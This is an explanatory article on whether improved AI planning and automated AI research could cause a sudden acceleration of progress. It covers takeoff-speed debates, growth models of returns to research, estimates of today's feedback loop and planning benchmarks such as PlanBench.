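# Will better AI planning cause a sudden acceleration? Forecasts, evidence and how to tell a real change from noise

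## What a sudden acceleration would be, and how planning could cause one

Since late 2024 AI systems have become much better at completing long tasks without help. Some of those tasks are part of AI research, so AI could help build better AI, which could then help build the next system. Researchers call this feedback loop recursive self-improvement, and its runaway form an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, with scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned that automating AI research could set off such an explosion, as Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026). The same month the futurist Ramez Naam made the sceptical case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). The dispute is about acceleration, meaning a lasting rise in the rate of progress. One impressive new model is not enough to show acceleration, since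 it may raise the level of capability without changing the rate of progress.

Planning means choosing and ordering actions that lead from a starting situation to a goal. For example, getting a family to the airport by noon means finding the passports before loading the taxi, and rearranging the rest of the morning if the taxi cancels. A reasoning model is a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 were the first reasoning models, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*.

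Developers give models this habit largely through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task many times and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The method needs a quick, dependable signal of success, so it works best on verifiable tasks, whose results a computer can check automatically, such as code that must pass tests and mathematics problems with known answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives choosing a new research direction as an example of a task where success is ill-defined or slow to show.

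### From better plans to faster progress

The argument for a sudden acceleration is a chain with four links:

1. Better planning lets AI finish longer tasks.
2. Longer tasks include AI research.
3. Automated research speeds up progress.
4. Faster progress compounds.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, briefly outlines how this could happen in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*. If trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. Some economic models predict that many years of progress would then be compressed into months. Each of these steps could happen without leading to the next.

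**Longer tasks.** A long task has many steps, and one unrepaired mistake can ruin it. Suppose a model gets each step right 99% of the time and mistakes are independent. It will complete a hundred steps without a mistake about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that chance rises to about 90%, and the model has about a 37% chance of completing a thousand steps. Small improvements in reliability therefore let a model complete much longer tasks. Better planning extends this further, because a system that notices a failed step and finds another route can still finish. METR measures the result as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Newsroom America reports that this length doubled about every four months on METR's original set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*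 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated the measure with longer and more open-ended work. Longer time horizons would not lead to a sudden acceleration if skill at tidy, well-defined tasks did not carry over to ordinary projects, where goals shift and a mistake can stay hidden for weeks.

**AI research.** Much of AI research is programming, which suits reinforcement learning very well. The rest is judgment: picking a question worth asking, deciding what evidence would answer it, and dropping an approach that isn't working. Models have done poorly in recent tests of this judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes a broader test. Its designers took research questions from unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a large machine-learning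 conference, and had AI agents design experiments, run them and evaluate the results. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the work. The agents coped with the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed.

That is as much a failure of planning as of taste, so better planning might fix it. But the training signal is weakest for this kind of judgment. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found speed-ups mostly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress may not have sped up on tasks whose answers are harder to check. If AI doesn't acquire that judgment, it will do a growing share of research work while people continue to choose the direction.

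**Faster progress.** Speeding up researchers' work does not necessarily speed up research as a whole. Suppose a project spends half its time on programming and half waiting for large training runs. If AI makes the programming ten times faster but doesn't shorten the waiting, the project takes 55% as long, so it moves about 1.8 times as fast. Even instant programming would only double the pace. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. A severe enough bottleneck would prevent faster researchers from speeding up research, and computing power for experiments is the obvious candidate.

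There is some evidence that the link already holds in part. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) note in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

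**Compounding.** The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who did much to popularise the term recursive self-improvement, explained compounding with a bond. If the bond pays $10 a year and the owner spends the interest, the total received is $10, then $20, then $30. If the owner buys more bonds with the interest, those bonds pay interest too, and the total grows faster each year. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that past trends are a bad guide to the future because the future contains a feedback loop of this sort that the past lacked.

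The philosopher Toby Ord describes several ways the compounding could stop. New ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. Training data, chips or the basic design of neural networks may limit progress. Each round of the loop also takes time, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, calls the generation time. Improving the software wrapped around a model can take seconds, improving the main training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades. The fast loops affect only a small part of what makes an AI better, so Ord expects them to stop producing gains unless the slow ones advance too.

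### A jump, a faster pace and a compounding pace

People use "acceleration" to mean at least three different things. The table uses invented numbers, where one unit is the progress a field makes in a year at its old pace. In every column but the first, an event at the start of year 1 doubles that year's progress.

| End of year | No change | One-off jump | Lasting faster pace | Compounding pace |
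|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 30 |

A one-off jump might come from a single trick that improves every later model by the same amount. The field then stays a year ahead of its old schedule. If the pace doubles permanently, the field makes two years' worth of progress every year, and its lead keeps growing. If the pace keeps compounding, say by doubling each year, it goes from twice the old pace to four times, then eight, then sixteen.

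Only the compounding pace resembles a singularity, and only loosely. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. If that pattern continued, the growth rate would keep rising, but the measure would still be finite on every future date. Ord thinks it more likely that the pace will rise while machines take over from people, then hold steady at a much faster level, and that a plateau will follow. On that view, the compounding pace ends when the generation time can shrink no further.

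A lasting faster pace could still do harm, even without a singularity. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed then held steady, each year would bring as much progress as human researchers would make in a decade. Governments and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

### Good, Vinge and the dispute over takeoff

Alan Turing suggested in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and in 1959 the statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen, as Muehlhauser (2012) records in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better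 machines than people can, and what he named an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century.

Good's argument starts from a machine that already outperforms everyone at every intellectual task. The process by which better planning leads to compounding progress starts much earlier, with systems that do part of the research, which is why people can now argue about whether it has begun.

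Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its other name, the singularity, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), because existing models of the world would stop working at that point. He expected it between 2005 and 2030. He drew an analogy with evolution. People solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does, because they can test ideas in their heads instead of trying them out in the world. Vinge expected machines that think faster still to bring another step of that size. He imagined the human era ending within a month or two of the decisive event, or perhaps a day or two. He also wrote that if no singularity were coming, people would see hardware performance begin to level off early in the 2000s, because engineers could not automate the increasingly complex work of design.

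The speed of the change, known as takeoff speed, became a separate dispute. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated it with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to advance far ahead of everything else on a timescale of "weeks or hours rather than years or decades". Hanson doubted that any single insight could do that. He thought minds, like cities, work well because of many interdependent details, and that nobody knows enough to redesign them all at once. Yudkowsky understood the opposing position to be that the whole economy would keep growing exponentially, but with a shorter doubling time. In the table's terms, Hanson was predicting a lasting faster pace and Yudkowsky a compounding one.

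The AI researcher Paul Christiano later took over the gradualist side and made its claim testable. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018) he predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A doubling now takes about 25 years. He reasoned that someone can usually build a slightly worse version of an invention first, so an AI that is mediocre at improving itself should come before one that is great at it. History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for times when world output doubled without an earlier doubling that had taken up to four times as long, and found candidates only before 3000 BC.

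Alexander (2022), in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, summarises Yudkowsky's reply that progress can be smooth on a measure people identify only afterwards and still look abrupt on the measures they care about. For instance, regulation might keep useful but imperfect AI out of the economy, and then economic output would hardly grow until very late. Yudkowsky also pointed to the step from chimpanzees to humans, in which a modest change in brains had enormous results. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies constantly work on usefulness and are unlikely to miss large, easy gains.

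The two camps were always closer than "fast" and "slow" suggest. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance. According to Alexander's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, a later gradualist model by the researcher Tom Davidson has AI going from 20% of human jobs (weighted by economic value) to all of them in about three years. Even continuous change can therefore leave very little time to react.

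### Why the patterns look alike at first

At the end of year 1, the table shows a 2 in all three columns where something happened, so even an observer who knew the field's progress exactly could not tell which pattern had begun. Real measurements are rough. If each figure could be off by one unit either way, a reading of 4 at the end of year 2 could come from either of the two patterns other than compounding, and a reading of 5 could come from a lasting faster pace or from compounding. By the end of year 3 the compounding column is clearly distinguishable from the others, but by then the field has made fourteen years' worth of progress.

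More precise measurements would help only up to a point. Ord shows that measuring a limited stretch of the curve cannot confirm or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the curve's shape, because the outcome depends on how the feedback behaves later.

A rise in pace may also be temporary. *METR time horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, which is roughly twice the old pace on a logarithmic scale. The author expected slower growth to return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing power and could no longer expand so quickly from a small base. While such a boost lasts, the data look the same as they would under a permanent change.

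Expert opinion is almost as unsteady as the data. According to 80,000 Hours, forecast timelines to transformative AI became much shorter after the first reasoning models, lengthened again in the second half of 2025, and gave way to predictions of an imminent intelligence explosion in early 2026. It says AI became a bit more useful every month over the same period.

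## Mathematical models of AI that improves AI

Whether AI progress can compound depends on how strongly each improvement in AI helps to produce the next one. Modellers usually express that dependence with a single growth equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures how good AI is, dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and k is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how the speed changes as AI gets better. If r is 1, AI that is twice as good improves twice as fast. If r is 0.5, it improves 1.4 times as fast, and if r is 1.5, it improves 2.8 times as fast.

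When r is exactly 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took. These times add up to a finite total, so if A starts at 1, it grows without limit as time approaches 1/(k(r − 1)) years.

The table takes A starting at 1 and k equal to 0.693 a year, which makes A double every year when r is 1.

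| Years elapsed | r = 0.5 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 5.1 | 10.6 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 32 | about 370 | – |
| 7 | 11.7 | 128 | over 40 million | – |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | after about 7.2 years | after about 2.9 years |

After one year, the last three columns differ by less than a fifth, so anyone estimating r by fitting such a curve to real capability scores has to rely on differences about that small.

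In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects A to become infinite. Researchers expect the equation to stop matching reality before then, but it could still be the best available description of a short period in which A rises by many orders of magnitude.

### From economic growth to automated research

Nobody can observe r directly, so modellers build it from two quantities that they can try to estimate. Both come from the economist Charles Jones, whose 1995 growth model explains why steady technological progress has needed ever more researchers:

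dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In this version A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is.

λ (lambda) measures the returns to adding researchers. It is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the pace. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses similar reasoning to argue that the doubled pace METR found at Anthropic implies a much larger speed-up in the research work itself, a figure that METR's Ajeya Cotra has tried to estimate.

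β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a constant number of researchers, each doubling of A divides the percentage growth rate by 2^β. So a fixed workforce cannot keep up even exponential growth. Jones's model produces steady growth only because the population, and with it the number of researchers, keeps rising.

Automation could remove that limit, since better AI amounts to more researchers. Let A now stand for efficiency, meaning how much AI work a given amount of computing power can do, and let C be the computing power available. The AI workforce is then L = CA. Putting that into Jones's equation gives:

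dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C stays fixed, this reduces to the first equation, with r = 1 + λ − β. Doubling efficiency doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies research output by 2^λ, while the growing difficulty of finding ideas divides it by 2^β. Growth therefore runs away if and only if λ exceeds β, which makes the exponent r greater than 1.

Some papers use r for the exponent in the growth equation, and others use it for the ratio λ/β, which might better be called the returns ratio. Both have their threshold at 1, but otherwise their values differ. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and the ratio is 1.5. With λ still at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the exponent is 1.5 and the ratio is 6. A reader who uses a published ratio as the exponent will get a date that is far off.

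*Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, in effect argues for a low λ and a high β. It predicts more loss and repetition as developers add agents and compute. It also cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's "complexity brake", the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

The derivation also leaves out gains in intelligence. A is efficiency, so the equation describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each worker no more intelligent than before. Ord treats this as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent.

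### Why a singularity needs ever shorter rounds

In the basic equation, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord shows that this result comes from the equation's particular form. If the speed of improvement is instead some general function f(A), increasing A by a small amount dA takes time dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the total time A takes to become infinite. There is a singularity if that total is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition.

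A speed proportional to A^1.2 meets the condition, but a speed of A log A does not. In the second case, A grows faster than any exponential because its number of digits grows exponentially, though A is still finite on every date. A could grow this way if it is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of that number, perhaps because they learn a little from one another.

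With smooth equations, few functions produce growth that is faster than exponential without reaching a singularity. But AI improves in separate rounds, each lasting one generation time, and in models that include those rounds, this kind of growth is the normal case.

In this example, each round doubles A. One developer needs six months for every round, while the other needs six months for the first and half as long for each round after that.

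| Rounds completed | A | Time if every round takes six months | Time if rounds keep halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2 | 4 | 12 months | 9 months |
| 3 | 8 | 18 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 16 | 24 months | 11.25 months |
| 10 | 1,024 | 60 months | 11.99 months |

If each round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds takes less than twelve months in total, so A exceeds every finite value within the year. If all rounds take the same time, A stays finite at every date, even if each round squares it, because only finitely many rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

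A singularity in Ord's model therefore requires generation times that shrink fast enough to have a finite sum, and gains that add up without limit. Far exceeding one requirement does not make up for missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the times have an infinite sum, so there is no singularity even when every round multiplies A by 2^A. Barely meeting both requirements is enough, as when the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to A.

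A singularity is unrealistic in practice because the twentieth round in the halving example would last about thirty seconds, too short to train anything substantial. Ord expects a minimum generation time, which would rule out a singularity but still allow growth faster than any exponential.

Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth stays faster than exponential if each round multiplies A by a larger factor than the last. If the factor stays the same, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential. In the example, if rounds stopped shrinking at one week, A would double every week from about the end of the first year until growth hit another limit.

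Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences derives a similar limit in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) using a reproduction number, the term epidemiologists use for the number of people each patient infects. For AI, it compares how much a small improvement in research ability raises later research productivity with how much harder it makes the next improvement. The effects of small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. In Jones's model, the reproduction number is λ/β. If it is 1.5 and a development cycle takes six months, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most 50% every six months, however many researchers or chips a company adds.

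The choice of measure also matters. A system's average time between mistakes becomes infinite when it stops making them, while its success rate on the same tasks only reaches 100%. Ord considers METR's time horizon somewhat similar. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks METR sets, but such a system could still learn slowly or have few original ideas.

### Estimates of the returns to software research

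The best-known attempt to estimate λ/β is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The paper examines what would happen if AI could do all AI research while the stock of computer hardware stayed fixed.

It starts with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers AI becomes twice as efficient, so the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling needs six papers and the one after that eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows down. If each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and even an infinite number of them would take only eight months in total. If each doubling needs exactly twice as many papers as the one before, progress neither speeds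 up nor slows down.

To find out which case is closer to reality, Forethought compares how fast software efficiency and research effort have grown. The ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. Epoch AI estimated it for the first five fields below, and Forethought made a cruder calculation for the last.

| Field | Efficiency doublings per doubling of research effort |
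|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Most of these are above 1, but only the image-recognition figure comes from a field close to modern AI, and its range includes 1. For language models, Forethought had only a preliminary analysis by Epoch, which suggested a value at least as high. The figure for algorithms in general is a median efficiency gain of 28% a year divided by a growth rate of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Forethought says to be especially skeptical of that figure.

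Its best guess for AI software, which relies partly on judgment, is 1 to 4. The researchers raise the estimate by up to a factor of two because better training combines with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and the software around a model. They allow perhaps another factor of two because efficiency measures miss the new abilities AI gains. They then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2 because historical progress came while computing power was growing quickly, and their scenario holds it fixed.

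The threshold lies within that final range. If software capacity first doubles in a month and the ratio is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the fourth is complete after fifteen months. With the same first doubling but a ratio of 2, the equation gives infinite capacity after about three and a half months. Forethought concludes that a software explosion is "at least decently likely" under these conditions, and such a range could not support a much stronger conclusion.

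### Experiments need computing power

That last cut, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, reflects the most serious objection to the software-only scenario, which is that AI researchers learn by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Epoch estimated that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, with experiments taking the rest. A million automated researchers with only as many chips as a thousand human researchers may spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

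How badly this hurts depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution. Below 1, the two inputs are complements, and the scarcer one holds back the result. Above 1, they are substitutes, and plenty of one can largely make up for a lack of the other. Suppose that labour and computing power count equally at the start, that labour then grows a hundredfold, and that computing power doesn't grow at all:

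| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in research output |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 30-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold |
| 0.5 | just under 2-fold |

With an elasticity of 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double output. In the terms of Jones's model, λ would fall towards zero as the AI workforce grew, soon dropping below β.

The evidence does not settle which row is right. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, computing power and labour are substitutes. In a second model, which assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI models, they are complements. The same data are therefore consistent with an intelligence explosion or with a compute bottleneck that prevents one, depending on whether small experiments are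 good enough.

Forethought gives some reasons to think they are. As software becomes more efficient, each experiment needs less computing power, so the same hardware can run more of them. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. A large AI workforce could also check designs for bugs, stop unpromising runs early and learn more from each result.

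However, researchers may have been finding the easy ideas at each new scale of computing, in which case new ideas would become scarcer once the scale stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme version in which an algorithmic improvement has no effect until there is enough training compute to exploit it. AI could then invent good methods that nobody could use yet. The paper adds that the historical pattern may be partly due to choice, since researchers who expect bigger computers every year have little reason to look for methods suited to a fixed amount of compute.

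Training time is a separate constraint from the number of chips, and it adds to the generation time. Forethought argues that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to train models faster. A thirtyfold gain, for example, could cut a training run to a third of its length and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. Forethought thinks training time would delay an explosion more than prevent it. Shorter training runs would still not bring the generation time close to zero, because testing also takes time.

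### Loops that build more chips

Computing power does not stay fixed, and AI could help to increase it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves algorithms, data and other software. In the chip technology loop, it designs better chips. In the chip production loop, it helps to build more chips, along with the factories and power supply they need. A software explosion needs only the first loop, a second type adds chip technology, and a full-stack explosion uses all three.

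Money drives much of the production loop. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes a hypothetical chip that costs $2 an hour to run and does the work of an office worker. The chip might earn $20 or even $200 an hour, and that money would pay for more chips, which would earn still more. A weaker form of this loop already exists, because AI companies whose models improve can raise and earn more money to spend on computing.

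Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of these loops add up, so a software loop too weak to sustain itself could still be part of a system that sustains itself. They expect the economic loops to be slower. Some of the obstacles are political, such as the local opposition that led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Economic models that include several feedback loops can give surprisingly low thresholds for explosive growth. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* puts the threshold at the automation of 13% of tasks. The figure assumes a Cobb–Douglas economy, in which the elasticity of substitution is 1 and slow progress on tasks that only humans can do never becomes a bottleneck. If such bottlenecks exist, and the article says they matter, adding AI workers has less and less effect and growth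 trails off, though automating new tasks quickly enough could offset this. Much of the disagreement between economic models comes from their assumptions about these bottlenecks.

### How strong is the loop today?

Forethought's range describes a future in which AI does all the research. Today people still do much of it, so an improvement in AI adds less to research effort than the equation L = CA implies. Cunningham and colleagues therefore break the loop into three factors and multiply them:

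- the returns ratio, λ/β;
- how much each gain in AI capability adds to research effort;
- how much each gain in efficiency adds to AI capability.

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or human labour. They call this self-sustaining acceleration.

They use a returns ratio of 1, because efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Historically, doubling efficiency has added about 4.5 ECI points. For the loop to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort, which means about 15% more effort per point.

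AI's effect on research effort is the least well-known number in the model. A rough estimate uses the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them about four times as productive by the end of a similar period. Spread over 16 points, that gain is 9% per point, a little under 60% of the strength needed to reach the threshold. Reaching it would have taken roughly a twelvefold gain.

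Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. But one estimate they list has efficiency rising tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research effort still only triples, the threshold drops to about 7% per point, and a fourfold gain, if real, would put the loop above it. However, research effort may be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

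Ramez Naam gives a lower estimate, calculating that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam illustrates this with the model from Cunningham and colleagues. If the other two factors keep the values above, a loop that weak means AI has made research only about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive over those 16 points. That range overlaps with the gains of 1.4 to 2 times that technical workers estimated for themselves in a METR survey.

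Naam's wider case assumes steep diminishing returns. On this view, each gain in AI produces a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more computing power and money, and perhaps better AI as well. According to Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the case also relies on OpenAI data showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a later essay by Naam (2026), contrasts benchmark results with such company data. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas support part of the argument. Smith reports that they found AI progress has sped up but each unit of it costs more than the last, and that their model suggests ideas are getting harder to find.

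Naam acknowledges that he could be wrong, noting that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. The opposing argument is that the current loop of AI improving AI is a poor guide to future ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes, thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from useless to excellent within a few years because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. Automated researchers would also work at about ten times human speed. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) expects superintelligence by 2030, but agrees that today's models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

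The growth equation helps show where the two sides disagree. As AI takes over the remaining research tasks, doubling efficiency comes closer to doubling the research workforce. The second and third factors then multiply to about 1, leaving only the returns ratio, reduced by any compute bottleneck. If the result is above 1, automation alone could push a loop that is five or ten times too weak today past the threshold. If it is below 1, full automation would bring a burst of progress that fades. Naam's figure is decent evidence that the loop does not sustain itself yet, but much weaker evidence about what happens after full automation.

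Crossing the threshold need not be permanent either, because AI may be good at improving only one part of the training process. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips uses half of their capacity, AI can at most double its efficiency before the gains run out. Cunningham and colleagues call these temporary accelerations growth spurts. In Burtsev's model, too, a self-amplifying period ends once the remaining improvements become hard enough to find, unless a new approach opens up more of them.

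### Conditions, not dates

These models identify what would have to be true for AI progress to become self-amplifying. Burtsev shows that spending more money can make progress very fast without making it self-amplifying, and that a self-amplifying loop can start so slowly that it looks like ordinary progress. Laboratories can also cross the threshold together when none would cross it alone. For example, if two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7 and their improvements spill over to each other at a strength of 0.4, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is above the threshold of 1.

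AI companies hold most of the missing numbers. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how quickly their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also suggest testing the compute bottleneck cheaply by asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report generation times as well.

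Until then, any date these equations produce depends mainly on the values chosen for their inputs. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham described their own calibration as "very loose" in a July note for METR (2026), and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. With λ at 0.6 and the starting pace from the first table, the singularity comes after 7.2 years if β is 0.4, after 14.4 years if β is 0.5, and never if β is 0.6. Forethought's range for the returns ratio, 0.5 to 2, allows β to be anywhere from 1.2 down to 0.3, so the same equation can give any result from never to less than five years.

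## Controlled tests of planning ability

The argument for a sudden acceleration starts from the premise that language models can plan. Until recently, many specialists held that they could not plan at all. If those specialists had been right, the argument would have failed even if the growth equations allow an acceleration. Researchers test the premise with puzzles that have complete rules, a fixed goal and an answer that a program can check.

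### How a planning test works

A classical planning task consists of a starting state, a goal, and a set of actions that change one state into another. Suppose block C sits on block A, and block B stands alone on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The only actions are moving a block to the table and moving it onto another block. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before the action is possible. To move a block to the table, it must have nothing on top of it. To move it onto another block, both blocks must have nothing on top of them.

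| Step | Action | Preconditions | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move C to the table | Nothing on C | All three blocks on the table |
| 2 | Move B onto C | Nothing on B or C | B on C, A on the table |
| 3 | Move A onto B | Nothing on A or B | A on B, B on C |

Order matters even in a puzzle this small. Once C is on the table, putting A on B achieves half of the goal, but A must then come off again so that B can go on C. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to about 59 million with ten, so trying them all soon becomes impractical.

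Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and a checking program simulates the proposed plan one action at a time. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) defines a plan as valid if every action is possible when it comes up and the final state meets the goal. Checking takes a single pass through the plan, so even a plan with a thousand steps is easy to grade, and a fluent explanation gets no credit.

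Block-stacking puzzles are common in textbooks, so words like "stack" and "table" might prompt a model to reproduce a familiar pattern without working out a plan. To find out how much a model relies on these words, researchers replace the names with meaningless strings, a method called obfuscation. The puzzle keeps the same states, actions and solutions, and a conventional planning program solves it just as easily. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) applied this method in stages to 40 block puzzles. Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, produced valid plans for 67.5% of them with ordinary names and for 40% once every action and relation had a meaningless name. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 40 puzzles.

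### The case that language models cannot plan

The best-known early test was PlanBench, released in 2023 by a group that included the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati. Models wrote plausible plans that failed when checked, especially when the names in a puzzle were meaningless. Kambhampati argued that language models can't plan, though they can help other software to plan. On this view, they match patterns in text without working out what each action changes. A system that reasoned about a puzzle would do equally well whatever the blocks were called.

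Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues recount that step-by-step prompting helped only when the prompts closely fitted the problem, and that models made their plans worse when they criticised their own work. Reliable outside checkers improved the plans. Kambhampati and colleagues therefore proposed having the model suggest plans and conventional software verify them. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) report in *SokoBench* that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 10–12% of puzzles in Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto marked squares, but about 43% when paired with planning software.

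Results from later reasoning models overturned the general claim. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on four sets of PlanBench tasks, two of them obfuscated. Gemini 3 Flash got about 97% right on each set without outside help. GPT-5.4 averaged only 28%, while GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, averaged 77%. This surprising gap suggests a difference in settings, such as how much reasoning each model did before it answered. A language model also graded the answers imperfectly. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 answers repeatedly, the scores on these sets varied by up to 10 percentage points.

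### Language models against classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, ran a much stricter test. They took eight types of task from the 2023 International Planning Competition, including block-stacking, elevator control, deliveries and Sokoban, and generated 45 new tasks of each type so that no model could have seen the answers. The new block puzzles have up to 477 blocks, compared with at most five in PlanBench, and some plans run to more than a thousand steps, compared with at most 16.

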